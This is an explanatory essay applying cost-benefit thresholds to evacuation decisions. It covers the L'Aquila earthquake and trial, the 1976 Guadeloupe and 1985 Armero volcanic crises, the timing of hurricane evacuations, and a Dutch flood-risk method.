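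In *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Douglas and Azarbakht (2020) mapped where in Europe short-term actions before a main shock would be worth their cost. Operational earthquake forecasting means continually updating earthquake probabilities and publishing them through official channels. They applied the cost-loss rule, with p as the chance of damaging shaking during the days an action lasts, and produced 96 maps for different combinations of inputs. Actions costing less than 1% of the loss they prevent were worthwhile in the moderately and highly seismic parts of the Mediterranean region. In northern Europe, actions would rarely be worthwhile unless they were extremely cheap or the hazard had risen enormously.

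Their list of possible actions runs from charging phones and securing household objects to sleeping outside, closing vulnerable buildings and moving people out of the region. They also cite figures that Woo proposed for Emilia, in northern Italy, in June 2012, a month after destructive earthquakes there. Restocking civil protection supplies would cost 1,000 euros and prevent a loss of 500,000, so its threshold is 0.2%. Removing the stocks from a petrochemical complex would cost 20,000 euros and prevent a loss of 20 million, so its threshold is 0.1%. A week's evacuation of L'Aquila, with w at 20,000, has a threshold of about 7%. A risk of 0.01% a day adds up to only 0.07% in a week, which is below the thresholds for even the two cheaper measures, but to 0.3% in a month, which is above both.

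In *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Woo (2017) arranges the options along a continuum and objects to treating the choice as evacuate or do nothing. Some actions, such as basic safety education, are worth taking in any earthquake zone without a forecast, while a general evacuation would need an "implausibly large" rise in probability. He warns that estimates of both p and L/C could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is a serious problem for borderline actions. Evacuating L'Aquila would have been justified only if both estimates were too low by the full factor of ten.

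ICEF recommended publishing probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as crises, and setting alert thresholds in advance by weighing costs and benefits. With a published figure, a family in a stone house could make a different decision from one in a modern flat. Officials could also have given Giuliani a better answer than a promise that nothing would happen. But the commission admitted that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to the long-term hazard maps behind building codes. Stronger houses protect their occupants whether or not anyone forecasts the earthquake.

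In *Decision support system for community earthquake drills*, Azarbakht and Douglas (2022) later studied drills as a cheap response to a raised risk. Böse (2024) describes a Swiss framework under development at ETH Zurich that includes forecasts of earthquake losses.

### Could the small earthquakes have revealed more?

The clustering models are based on the number of earthquakes but hold the mix of small and large ones fixed. Gulia and colleagues asked what happens if the mix can change too. Seismologists describe this mix with the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become rarer by a factor of 10^b for each unit increase in magnitude. The b-value (unrelated to the day cost b) is usually close to 1, so magnitude 5 earthquakes are about a tenth as common as magnitude 4 earthquakes. In laboratory experiments, the b-value falls as stress builds up in a rock before the rock breaks.

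Around L'Aquila the b-value was 1.0 in the years before the swarm and 0.66 in the last week before the main shock. This drop greatly affected the forecast because the researchers were projecting from earthquakes of magnitude 1.3 up to magnitude 6.3. With a b-value of 1.0, one in 100,000 earthquakes above magnitude 1.3 reaches 6.3, compared with about one in 2,000 at 0.66. This fiftyfold difference accounts for nearly all of the increase from 0.01% to 0.45% a day.

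Three days before the main shock, the risk to people in the weakest buildings passed the evacuation threshold at $50 a day. For the whole city, with F at about 0.5%, a forecast 0.45% chance of such an earthquake that day would barely justify leaving at $20 a day, and would not at $50.

The projection makes the forecast sensitive to small errors in the b-value. Gulia and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.05 on the final b-value, which changes the forecast by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction when projected over five magnitude units. In the quiet years before 2009, the same method produced forecasts up to about ten times higher or lower than the long-term average. But the fall in b-value at L'Aquila stands out from other changes across Italy in the same period by three standard deviations, so random variation is unlikely to explain it.

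A more serious weakness is that the researchers studied L'Aquila because they knew how it had ended. If two teams had published forecasts of 0.01% and 0.45% beforehand, the earthquake would have supported the second over the first by 45 to 1. That support is much weaker when the method is chosen after the earthquake. The study also gives no figure for false alarms, in which the b-value falls this far but no large earthquake follows. Gulia and colleagues accept these limits and call their work a case study. They want the method tested on many past sequences, including harmless ones, and then on future earthquakes, before anyone considers using it in a real crisis. The result is a promising reason to watch the b-value, but not yet a basis for evacuation.

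### The trial

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. According to Jordan, they alleged that the seven had given the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information" about the danger. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that prosecutors argued De Bernardinis's reassurance had convinced residents to sleep indoors that night. The trial therefore concerned the minor precaution of sleeping outdoors, not whether officials should have evacuated the city. Scientific societies protested that Italy was punishing researchers for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, but the charges were about what the seven had told the public.

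In October 2012 the court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. An appeals court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, as Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015 and also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Some families were still pursuing civil claims in July 2024, when a court in L'Aquila upheld a ruling that effectively put seven young victims at fault. The court also ordered their relatives to pay legal costs, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024).

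The 2012 convictions probably changed how officials weighed false alarms against missed events. Marzocchi and Woo had worried about scientists who delay because they fear blame for a false alarm. An official who faces prison for a missed event has the opposite incentive, and may order evacuations that residents would not choose for themselves. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* reported six months after the verdict that Italian authorities were ordering evacuations much more readily, and some people thought too readily. Anne Thornley-Bennett, who lives in Barga, left home on 31 January 2013 after the council warned of a major earthquake, although she was certain that nobody can predict one.

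## Guadeloupe 1976 and Nevado del Ruiz 1985: leaving without an eruption, staying through one

At L'Aquila the chance of a large earthquake on any one day was about one in 10,000, too low to justify emptying the city. At two volcanoes, scientists put the chance of disaster at better than one in ten, and officials made opposite choices. On Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, more than 70,000 people left home in 1976, many of them for four months, and no major eruption followed. In Colombia in 1985, officials did not evacuate the town of Armero, and a mudflow from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed about 22,000 of its people in one night.

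### Four months away from La Soufrière

Earthquakes under La Soufrière, a volcano in the south-west of Guadeloupe, became more frequent from July 1975. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) give a detailed timeline of the crisis in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*. By March 1976 the island's observatory was recording about 40 times the normal number of earthquakes, and the prefect, who represented the French state there, had issued an evacuation plan. On 8 July a steam explosion caused 20 minutes of darkness, and 25,000 people fled without being ordered to. Two days later the prefect asked them to return to normal life, and nearly all were home by 22 July.

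A steam explosion throws out old rock and is dangerous mainly near the vent. The experts disagreed about whether fresh magma was rising behind the steam. If it was, the volcano might erupt like Mount Pelée on nearby Martinique, which destroyed the town of St Pierre in 1902. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories for a Paris institute, saw no sign of magma. He left for Ecuador in late July and recommended John Tomblin, a volcanologist based in Trinidad, as an adviser. On 10 August Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if so, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall.

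Within three days, scientists reported that 40% of the latest ash was fresh glass, a sign of new magma near the surface. The glass was probably old pumice from an eruption in 1530. On 15 August Tomblin and two French volcanologists told officials that the process was "irreversible", and the prefect ordered everyone out. By nine that evening 73,600 people had left and about 2,000 had refused to. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000, though six days earlier Tomblin had put the chance of no large eruption at seven in eight.

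The officials' main fear was a second St Pierre. The French president had visited in May and asked for a zero-risk policy. Komorowski, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States*, write that the authorities tried to prevent any deaths from the volcano without fully considering the social harm of an evacuation. There was also a political fear. In a research proposal from the late 1970s, *Disaster Prediction and Political Decision*, de Grazia recorded the view that the government would have been accused of racism if it had left a largely black population in place and disaster had struck. In the linear cost model, zero risk means an infinite w, which would keep southern Guadeloupe empty permanently.

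Tazieff returned at the end of August and contradicted the alarming assessments. An explosion at the summit then injured him. In September the Los Alamos laboratory reported no fresh glass in the July ash. In November an international committee endorsed the August order but judged the direct risk now low, and the evacuation ended on 15 December. The volcano produced 26 explosions in all and killed nobody.

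### The probability that would have justified leaving

If all 73,600 people had stayed away for the full 122 days, they would have lost 9.0 million person-days. The true figure is lower, because officials reopened some districts from September. If w is 9,000, as Marzocchi and Woo assumed for Vesuvius, and F is 10%, the threshold probability is 122/(9,000 × 0.1), or about 14%.

That w may be too high for Guadeloupe. Hincks and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $342 million, about 60% of the island's yearly GDP. If everyone on Guadeloupe had stopped working for four months, the island would have lost only a third of a year's output. Well under a third of its people were evacuated, so each evacuee's day away must have cost more than five times the average daily output per person. Part of this cost was lasting damage. Komorowski and colleagues explain that the government was already moving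 the banana port from the town of Basse-Terre to Pointe-à-Pitre, and that the evacuation hastened Basse-Terre's decline. If a day away cost five times as much as Marzocchi and Woo's method assumes, w falls from 9,000 to 1,800, and the higher weight from the Auckland study falls from 17,000 to 3,400.

| Fraction killed (F) | w = 1,800 | w = 3,400 | w = 9,000 | w = 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | 72% | 27% | 14% |
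| 10% | 68% | 36% | 14% | 7% |
| 30% | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2% |

Tomblin's 12.5% is above only four of these thresholds. It is just below the threshold for w = 9,000 and F = 10%, but he did not say what period his estimate covered, and for three months away that threshold would be 10%.

Hincks and colleagues later estimated the probability of an eruption from the evidence available in 1976. They built a network linking hidden conditions, such as rising magma, to observations, such as earthquakes, gas and ash. In 2007 seven volcanologists estimated how likely each observation would be under each condition. The researchers used Bayes' rule to turn the 1976 record into probabilities for the next three months. They put the chance of a magmatic eruption at about 30% from 9 July and about 40% at the end of August, when the chance of no eruption was 50%. They conclude that the evacuation was rational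 and defensible. A probability of 40% exceeds nine of the twelve thresholds in the table, and 30% exceeds eight.

The estimate had already reached 30% before anyone reported glass, so the mistake about the glass doesn't explain why it was high. On these figures, the case for leaving was about as good in July, when the prefect was asking people to go home.

But 30–40% is probably too high, and Hincks and colleagues concede that some of their estimates may be too high. Their network ignored explosions that had already happened, so it gave only about a 10% chance of a steam eruption in three months, while the volcano was producing 17 steam explosions in four months. The historical record suggests a figure lower than 30–40%, because none of the five earlier steam eruptions since 1635 had turned into a magmatic one. A standard correction for short records, which adds one imaginary case of each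 outcome, gives a one-in-seven chance (14%). That may be too low, since none of the five followed a year of growing earthquakes.

The order was therefore reasonable for the towns nearest the volcano, where F was highest, but doubtful for the zone as a whole. A new risk map in September showed that two of the evacuated districts, Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants, were much less threatened than officials had thought.

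### One night at Armero

Armero stood where a river canyon opens out below Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano. A mudflow crossed the site in 1845 and killed 1,000 people. When the volcano began to show signs of unrest in late 1984, Colombia asked the United Nations for help, and the UN sent Tomblin, the volcanologist who had given the odds on Guadeloupe. According to the National Academies Press' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, in March 1985 he recommended seismographs, a risk map and an evacuation plan.

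Colombia's geological institute, INGEOMINAS, noted that earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time. In October it reported that if Ruiz erupted, catastrophic mudflows were 100% certain, and its map showed mud covering all of Armero. Scientists largely agreed on where the mud would go, but nobody could say when it would come. Flórez and Garzón describe a report to the Colombian congress that warned of a likely eruption within months or years.

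Colombia's Congress complained that the warnings might scare the public, and local officials feared panic, though investigators later found no evidence of panic. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concluded that the government would not accept the economic or political damage from an early evacuation or a false alarm, which made catastrophe "a calculated risk". Woo (2018), in *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, added that a guerrilla war was taking up the attention of the government and the army.

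The National Academies Press' *The Warning Period* reconstructs the last day, 13 November, from accounts that do not always agree:

- At about 3 p.m. a steam explosion sent up a column of ash, which began falling on Armero two hours later.
- At 5 p.m. the regional emergency committee met in Ibagué, the state capital, and named Armero among the towns that should prepare to evacuate.
- At about 7:30 p.m. the Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly radioed an order to evacuate, for local officials to carry out. In Armero, a priest and radio announcements had been telling people to stay calm.
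- Just after 9 p.m. the main eruption began and melted part of the ice cap.
- Some time after 11 p.m. the mud reached the town.

Local officials had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in under half an hour. When the mud arrived, the mayor was reportedly saying over amateur radio that there wasn't much danger. On Guadeloupe one prefect could order everyone out, but in Colombia the warning had to pass from scientists through a regional committee to local officials, and no general order reached the residents. The committee had intended to refine its emergency plans two days later.

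*The eruption of Nevado del Ruiz*, a History.com article, puts the death toll at three quarters of Armero's 28,700 inhabitants, so F was about 0.75. If a night away counts as one person-day and w is 9,000, the threshold for leaving that night was 1/(9,000 × 0.75), or one in 6,750. Even if a death counted as only 100 days away from home, the threshold would have been 1.3%. Nobody published a probability for that evening, but the volcano had been restless for a year and ash was falling on the town, so an estimate below one in 6,750 would have been hard to justify.

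A much longer evacuation would probably have been justified too. The threshold for a three-month evacuation is 1.3%. INGEOMINAS didn't specify the period its 25% estimate covered, but even if that risk were spread evenly over five years, the chance in any three months would be about 1.25%, just below the threshold. If everyone had left after a small eruption on 11 September and stayed away until 13 November, they would have lost 1.8 million person-days, about 84 for each life saved.

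Major eruptions at Ruiz have come every 160 to 400 years, so in a quiet period the chance of one on a given day is at most about one in 58,000. The always-leave policy, which keeps people away permanently, would be justified only if w were above 78,000. The threshold would be somewhat lower if the townspeople settled elsewhere.

*The Warning Period* casts doubt on whether a vague call to leave home in darkness and rain would have worked. That is a good reason to expect the call to have saved fewer lives, but not a reason to withhold it, since each household that left would have given up one night to escape a 75% chance of death if the mud came. The doubt supports moving people earlier, in daylight and with an explanation.

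### Thresholds 900 times apart

| | Guadeloupe | Armero |
|---|---|---|
| Time away | 122 days | One night |
| Fraction killed (F) | 10% (assumed) | 75% (observed) |
| Threshold at w = 9,000 | 14% | 0.015% |
| Estimate available beforehand | 12.5% | 25%, with no date |
| Result | Up to 9.0 million person-days lost | About 22,000 deaths |

Guadeloupe's threshold is about 900 times Armero's because its evacuation lasted 122 times as long and its assumed F is less than a seventh as large. Refusing a long evacuation of Guadeloupe at a 10% risk would therefore have been consistent with ordering people out of Armero for a night at a 0.1% risk.

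The two losses would be equal if one death counted as about 410 person-days, a little over a year. At w = 9,000, the deaths at Armero were as bad as 22 evacuations like the one on Guadeloupe. Woo warns that people tend to judge such decisions by how they turned out, so an official who orders several evacuations like Guadeloupe's and prevents one disaster like Armero's may be remembered mostly for the false alarms.

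### One more day

In August 1976 nobody on Guadeloupe had to choose between no evacuation and four months of one. Once people have left, officials can reconsider every day. Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, compares the cost of one more day away with the deaths it might prevent. If r is the chance of an eruption that day, one more day costs bN and prevents an expected loss of r × aFN, so the daily rule for a steady danger applies again. People should stay away as long as

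r > 1/(wF).

With w at 9,000 and F at 10%, the limit is one in 900, or 0.11% a day.

The rule can keep people away for months because a quiet day may do little to lower the danger of the next one. Suppose Tomblin's 12.5% chance of an eruption is spread evenly over the next 90 days. After 80 quiet days, the chance that the eruption is still to come has fallen to 1.6%, but all of it is concentrated in the last ten days, so the daily risk is slightly higher than it was at the start. Under the rule, people should therefore stay away for the full 90 days and then go home.

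Suppose instead that if an eruption is coming, it has a one in 45 chance of starting each day, however long people have waited. The average wait is still 45 days, but the daily risk now falls over time because each quiet day makes it less likely that an eruption is coming.

| Quiet days so far | Spread evenly: still to come | Spread evenly: risk today | One in 45 a day: still to come | One in 45 a day: risk today |
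|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.14% | 12.5% | 0.28% |
| 30 | 8.7% | 0.14% | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 45 | 6.7% | 0.15% | 5.0% | 0.11% |
| 60 | 4.5% | 0.15% | 3.6% | 0.08% |
| 80 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 2.4% | 0.05% |

In this version people should go home after 45 days, half as long as in the other version. Both versions start from the same 12.5% chance of an eruption, so officials can't plan the return if scientists give them only that overall chance.

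Hincks and colleagues' estimate of 30–40% over three months is equivalent to 0.4–0.6% a day. It stayed high until the end of November, so at w = 9,000, under the daily rule, people would have stayed out of the main danger area for about as long as the prefect kept them out. At w = 1,800 the limit rises to 0.56% a day, and it is doubtful whether the rule would have justified keeping them out on most of those days.

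A wrong estimate of r can do a lot of harm under this rule, because officials act on it again each morning. If they believe the daily risk is 0.4% when it is really 0.04%, they may take a long time to discover the mistake, because even at 0.4% a day the chance of 122 days without an eruption is about 61%.

### Partial returns

Officials can also let people back for part of the day. Woo's example is Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed at least 58 hikers in September 2014. He valued a day's hike at $100 and a life at $10 million, so w was 100,000 outings per death. About a fifth of the hikers on the mountain died, and hikers were exposed for about a fifth of the day, so a hiker's chance of dying if the volcano erupted that day was one in 25. Closing the crater was therefore worthwhile if the daily chance of an eruption was above one in 4,000.

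The prefect of Guadeloupe used the same idea. From 6 September people could go to work in most of the zone between 5:30 a.m. and 6 p.m., though they needed individual permits for the towns nearest the volcano. If such a day recovers three quarters of what a person loses by evacuating and carries half of a full day's danger, it is worthwhile at up to one and a half times the normal limit, or 0.17% a day. Later that month officials installed sirens in the areas open by day, which should have reduced F as well.

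Switching between evacuation and return causes disruption of its own, as with earthquake alarms, so officials should wait until the risk is somewhat below the limit before sending people back, especially if a second evacuation is likely.

### The days already lost

After 100 days, 73,600 evacuees have lost 7.36 million person-days. Officials cannot recover those days whether people go home or stay away, so the days already lost should not affect the decision.

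Suppose the daily risk has fallen to 0.05%. One more day away means losing 73,600 person-days to prevent 3.7 deaths on average, which are worth about 33,000 person-days at w = 9,000. The loss is greater than the benefit, so people should go home. An official who keeps them away so that the first 100 days "won't have been for nothing" adds a net loss of about 40,000 person-days each day.

The error can also send people home too soon, which is deadlier. If the risk is 0.2%, another day away prevents 14.7 deaths on average, worth about 132,000 person-days, so people should stay away. An official who lets them return because the island has already suffered enough is making this error.

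The past does matter when it changes what to expect. A quiet month is evidence about the volcano, and b may have risen as evacuees' savings ran out. Officials also have reputations to protect, and sending people home can look like admitting a false alarm. The prefect, who had announced near-certainty in August, had more credibility to lose than someone who had quoted Tomblin's odds. That loss may harm the official, but it should carry no weight in a decision about other people's homes.

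The evacuees went home in December. Nine more explosions followed between January and March 1977, some among the largest of the crisis, but nobody died. These were steam explosions, which the committee had considered a low direct risk to the towns, though the absence of deaths doesn't prove that the return was well timed.

### Going home too early

Other evacuees have died after going back. *Livelihoods, Wellbeing and the Risk to Life During Volcanic Eruptions* examines eruptions between 1986 and 2015 that directly killed at least five people. About 63% of the deaths came after the first week of activity, and more than 44% of those involved people who had returned to a known danger zone. (The abstract gives the 63% as a share of deaths, but the main text gives it as a share of fatal incidents.) At Merapi in Indonesia in 2010, the most violent phase came more than a week after the first deadly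 eruption.

People who return can't count on another warning before an eruption. Woo cites an analysis in which no change in alert level came before almost 80% of eruptions.

On Montserrat, another Caribbean island, farmers had crops in the hills and could seldom find new land during an evacuation that lasted years. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes : Eruption Roulette* suggested that the island might repeat Guadeloupe's long evacuation without a big eruption. On 25 June 1997 the volcano killed people who had gone back into the exclusion zone.

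Some of those trips may have been reasonable gambles. Suppose a farmer would give up ten days of normal life to save a crop, one two-hour visit would save it, and an eruption during the visit would be fatal. With w at 9,000, the visit is worthwhile if the chance of an eruption that day is below about 1.3%, twelve times the limit for the population as a whole. If saving the crop takes 100 visits, the limit falls to 0.013%. A farmer who judges each trip by the last one, which went well, can easily miss the difference.

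Bad shelters also drive people back. During the 1979 eruption on St Vincent, about two thirds of evacuees lived in 59 official shelters, where they complained of crowding, sick children and poor organisation. Many visited their homes by day, partly to guard against thieves. Officials had told them to turn their animals loose; some ate the crops, and others died or were stolen. Guards for empty villages and fodder for livestock would have reduced what evacuees lost each day they were away, making them less tempted to return while the volcano was still dangerous.

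## Hurricanes and floods: deciding before the forecast is sharp

On Guadeloupe, nobody knew whether or when La Soufrière would erupt. With a hurricane, forecasters can usually tell days in advance that a dangerous storm is coming and roughly when it will reach land. The main uncertainty is where it will hit. Later forecasts will narrow this down, but a large city takes so long to empty that officials often have to decide before those forecasts are available.

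### Two or three days ahead

Before Hurricane Harvey, the mayor of Houston decided against evacuating the area's 6.5 million people and told them to prepare at home. Kolen and van Gelder (2018), in *Risk-Based Decision-Making for Evacuation in Case of Imminent Threat of Flooding*, cite an estimate of 78 deaths in Houston from Harvey, fewer than the roughly 100 that resulted from the evacuation before Hurricane Rita in 2005. They consider a complete evacuation before a flood in the Netherlands almost impossible in the time available.

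People without cars also need an early start. Dregmans (2020), in *Decision-making on pre-disaster evacuation strategies in danger of cyclone induced floods*, simulated evacuations ahead of cyclones Idai and Kenneth in Mozambique, where many people would have had to walk. In both cases, if the order came later than about two days before landfall, some people in danger could not get out in time. Earlier orders moved many people who would have been safe at home. Shelters on high ground inside the threatened area allowed a later order because people had a shorter walk.

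Two or three days out, the forecast is still vague. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's forecast track, wide enough to contain the storm's centre about two thirds of the time. The Center counts a storm as striking a city if the storm's centre passes within 65 nautical miles. Kim and Bickel, in *Roads or Radar*, list the cone's radius for 2007 and suggest treating it as the standard deviation of the landfall point. For a city on the forecast track, this gives the following chances of a strike.

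| Hours before landfall | Radius of the cone (nautical miles) | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 326 | 16% |
| 72 | 179 | 28% |
| 48 | 124 | 40% |
| 24 | 69 | 65% |
| 12 | 39 | 90% |

Three days out, the storm was therefore more likely to miss than hit even the city in the middle of the cone. The true chances of a hit were probably somewhat higher, because the radius also covers errors in the storm's speed, which don't affect where it lands.

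An early forecast also gives threatened cities similar chances of a strike. In Kim and Bickel's example, four periods before landfall, every city in the cone has a 5–8% chance of being hit. One period before landfall, the chance is 31% for a city in the centre and close to zero for cities near the edge of the original cone.

### Three false alarms for each correct evacuation

Eva Regnier, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, worked out what this uncertainty means for evacuation orders in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008). Regnier used the tracks of past storms to build a Markov model of how Atlantic storms move, in which the chances of each next move depend only on the storm's current state. For an early version, described in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr divided the ocean into cells of one degree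 of latitude by one of longitude and counted where past storms had gone from each cell. Combining the probabilities of successive moves gives the probability that a storm in a given place will eventually strike a given city.

Regnier found that if officials want at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. For every 100 hurricanes that strike, officials would order evacuations before 90, and they would also order at least 285 evacuations for storms that went elsewhere.

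More than three false alarms for each correct evacuation may still be acceptable. At that rate, if each evacuation lasts five days, residents spend about 21 days away from home for each hurricane they escape. If the hurricane would kill 1% of those who stayed, evacuating on these warnings is better than never leaving when w is above about 2,100 person-days, which is far below the values in the Auckland comparison. If 90% of evacuations are false alarms, w must be above 5,000 person-days.

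Those figures are averages, though, so the 10% limit could still be too strict. To miss so few hurricanes, officials have to order some evacuations when the chance of a strike is well below the 24% average. At 3%, for example, leaving for five days would require a w of about 16,700. A limit on missed events therefore implies a weight ratio too.

Regnier also estimated that cutting the lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs, though the savings vary widely by place. According to Kim and Bickel, this estimate covers the region around each city and assumes that officials evacuate 460 miles of coast. An evacuation can cost over a million dollars per mile, so avoiding one of that length could save more than $460 million. Evacuating only low-lying districts would cost less, so avoiding it would also save less.

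### What six hours are worth

A day is a lot to cut from an evacuation, but smaller cuts also help. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) examined the National Hurricane Center's forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, for some regions with lead times of 48–72 hours, each six-hour cut in lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. If each cut removes a tenth of the remaining rate, four of them would bring a rate of 76% down to about 50%. Officials would then order about one unnecessary evacuation for each necessary one, instead of about three.

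Forecasts have also improved since 2007. *America Needs Fully Funded Hurricane Forecasting*, by an atmospheric scientist in The Maritime Executive, says that recent 96-hour track forecasts are about as accurate as 24-hour forecasts were in the early 1990s. CIRA's *New Publication*, which summarizes the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), states that Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 beat the 2020–2024 average at every lead time. In the eastern North Pacific, track errors were 15–30% below the average for those years, a record. Regnier's 76% is therefore probably too high for a city that still needs the same lead time today.

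Better track forecasts solve only part of the problem. Intensity forecasts did badly in the Atlantic in 2025 because several storms strengthened very quickly. Intensity affects F, so a city could reasonably expect a weak hurricane, decide not to evacuate, and then face a strong one with no time left to leave.

Even so, better forecasts have saved a lot of money. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* covers every hurricane that made landfall in the United States from 2005 to 2022, and finds that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut total costs by 23%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. Those costs include both damage and spending on protection.

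### Leave now or wait

The threshold p* = d/(wF) compares leaving now with never leaving. Officials facing a hurricane can also wait for the next forecast before deciding. Waiting does almost no harm if the storm turns away, but if it keeps coming, a later order leaves more people on the road or at home when it arrives.

Let U be the share of residents who would still be in danger at landfall if officials gave the order now. Counting losses in person-days per resident, leaving now costs d days plus p × wFU for the people who don't get out. Let V(p) be the lowest expected loss that officials can achieve from this point on, when the chance of a strike is p. The Bellman equation, which also applies to earthquake alarms with switching costs, is then

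V(p) = min{ d + p × wFU, E[V_next(p′)] }.

The first term is the loss from leaving now. The second is the loss from waiting, where p′ is the chance of a strike in the next forecast, V_next is the lowest loss achievable once that forecast is out, and E is the average over the possible next forecasts. After the last chance to leave, V is p × wF. Officials can solve the equation backwards by finding the best choice at the last opportunity, then working out whether to wait for it.

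The possible values of p′ have to average out to p. If forecasters expected tomorrow's estimate to be higher on average, they should already have raised today's.

Take a city where w is 10,000 and a direct strike would kill 1% of those who stayed, so wF is 100 person-days per resident. An evacuation lasts five days, so the threshold is 5%. The storm is 72 hours away and the chance of a strike is 10%, twice the threshold. An order now would get everybody out. The next forecast comes at 48 hours. An order then would leave 20% of residents behind, and any later order would come too late for anyone to leave.

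Forecasters expect the 48-hour forecast to put the chance of a strike at either 34%, with probability one in four, or 2%, with probability three in four. The weighted average is 10%.

| Forecast at 48 hours | Loss from leaving then | Loss from staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 5 + 0.34 × 20 = 11.8 | 34 | Leave |
| 2% | 5 + 0.02 × 20 = 5.4 | 2 | Stay |

The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.25 × 11.8 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.45 person-days per resident, compared with 5 for leaving now and 10 for never leaving. Waiting is best, even though the chance of a strike is already twice the level at which leaving now beats never leaving.

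For every 100,000 residents, waiting saves an average of 375,000 person-days but leads to 32 deaths that an immediate order would have prevented. That is about 11,700 person-days per death, so waiting is best only if w is below that figure. If w is below about 1,840, the city shouldn't evacuate even at 34%. Under the simple threshold, the city would evacuate immediately at any w above 5,000, which is the wrong choice when w is between 5,000 and 11,700.

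The answer also depends on how many people a later order would leave behind.

| Share left behind by an order at 48 hours | Expected loss from waiting | Best choice at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.75 | Wait |
| 10% | 3.60 | Wait |
| 20% | 4.45 | Wait |
| 30% | 5.30 | Leave |
| 40% | 6.15 | Leave |

The break-even point is about 26%. So officials who don't know how fast their roads can clear the city can't tell whether to wait, however good the forecast is.

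Waiting also helps only if the next forecast will be more informative. If the chance of a strike were certain to stay at 10%, an order at 48 hours would lose 7 person-days per resident, and everybody should leave at once. Kim and Bickel calculate that shrinking the cone to 70% of its radius roughly doubles the variance of the next estimate. Better forecasting therefore gives officials a stronger reason to wait, but they need to order the evacuation while the roads can still handle the traffic.

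### How much waiting saves

Kim and Bickel solved a longer version with ten decision points and a storm whose expected strength can change. At the first decision point, if the storm was expected to land in the upper half of Category 1, the weakest class of hurricane, it was best to wait when the chance of a strike was between 5% and 50%, and to act when it was 55% or higher. With a Category 4 storm, it was best to act at 10% or higher. At the last decision point, acting was never worthwhile for the Category 1 storm, because too little time remained to prevent much loss. These figures are based on invented costs, so they show how the best choice changes over time but are not thresholds a city could adopt.

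Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, used historical storm tracks to measure the benefit for targets at Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. They compared two decision makers with the same forecasts. One applies the simple threshold to each new forecast, and the other also accounts for how much forecasts will improve later. Planning ahead in this way reduced expected costs by up to 8%. In their earlier version, officials prepare only if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting. In the example above, C is 5 and pL minus the value of waiting is 4.45 (10 − 5.55), so officials should hold off.

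The 8% saving is fairly small because both decision makers wait whenever the probability is below the threshold. They differ only when the probability is above it and waiting is still better. The example above is such a case, with a saving of 11%, but a long record will contain many storms for which both make the same choice.

Even a small percentage can be worth having where false alarms are expensive. Taylor (2007) estimated that fully evacuating the Marine Corps bases in eastern North Carolina costs $30–50 million, and developed a decision aid for the bases' commanders.

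Marzocchi and Woo's next-bulletin rule for Naples makes a similar comparison for a single step. However, officials can work out when the last chance to leave will be before a hurricane, but not before an eruption, because only the hurricane has an approximate arrival time.

### A Dutch exercise at 40%

Kolen and van Gelder developed a cost-benefit method for the Netherlands, where the government already puts a money value on lives when it decides how strong to make its dikes. Their method adds two items to the basic formula: deaths caused by the evacuation and belongings saved by it. In the present notation, the threshold is

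p* = (bNd + aM) / (aS + G),

where S is the number of lives that an evacuation would save if the flood came, M is the number of people it would kill whether or not the flood came, and G is the value of the goods that people would move to safety. If M and G are zero and everyone gets out, S is FN and the formula reduces to d/(wF).

They applied it to a flood from the sea in dike ring 14, a large area in the west of the Netherlands. They valued a life at 6.7 million euros and assumed that an evacuation would kill 25 people and stop half the Dutch economy for a week, at a cost of 6 billion euros. Nobody knows how much property people would save, so they tried a high and a low figure.

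| Lives saved if the flood comes | Threshold if 12 billion euros of goods are saved | Threshold if 12 million euros of goods are saved |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | Never evacuate |
| 1,000 | 33% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 24% | 46% |
| 6,000 | 12% | 15% |

If officials cared only about deaths, the threshold for saving 6,000 lives would be 0.4%, because the evacuation itself would kill 25 people.

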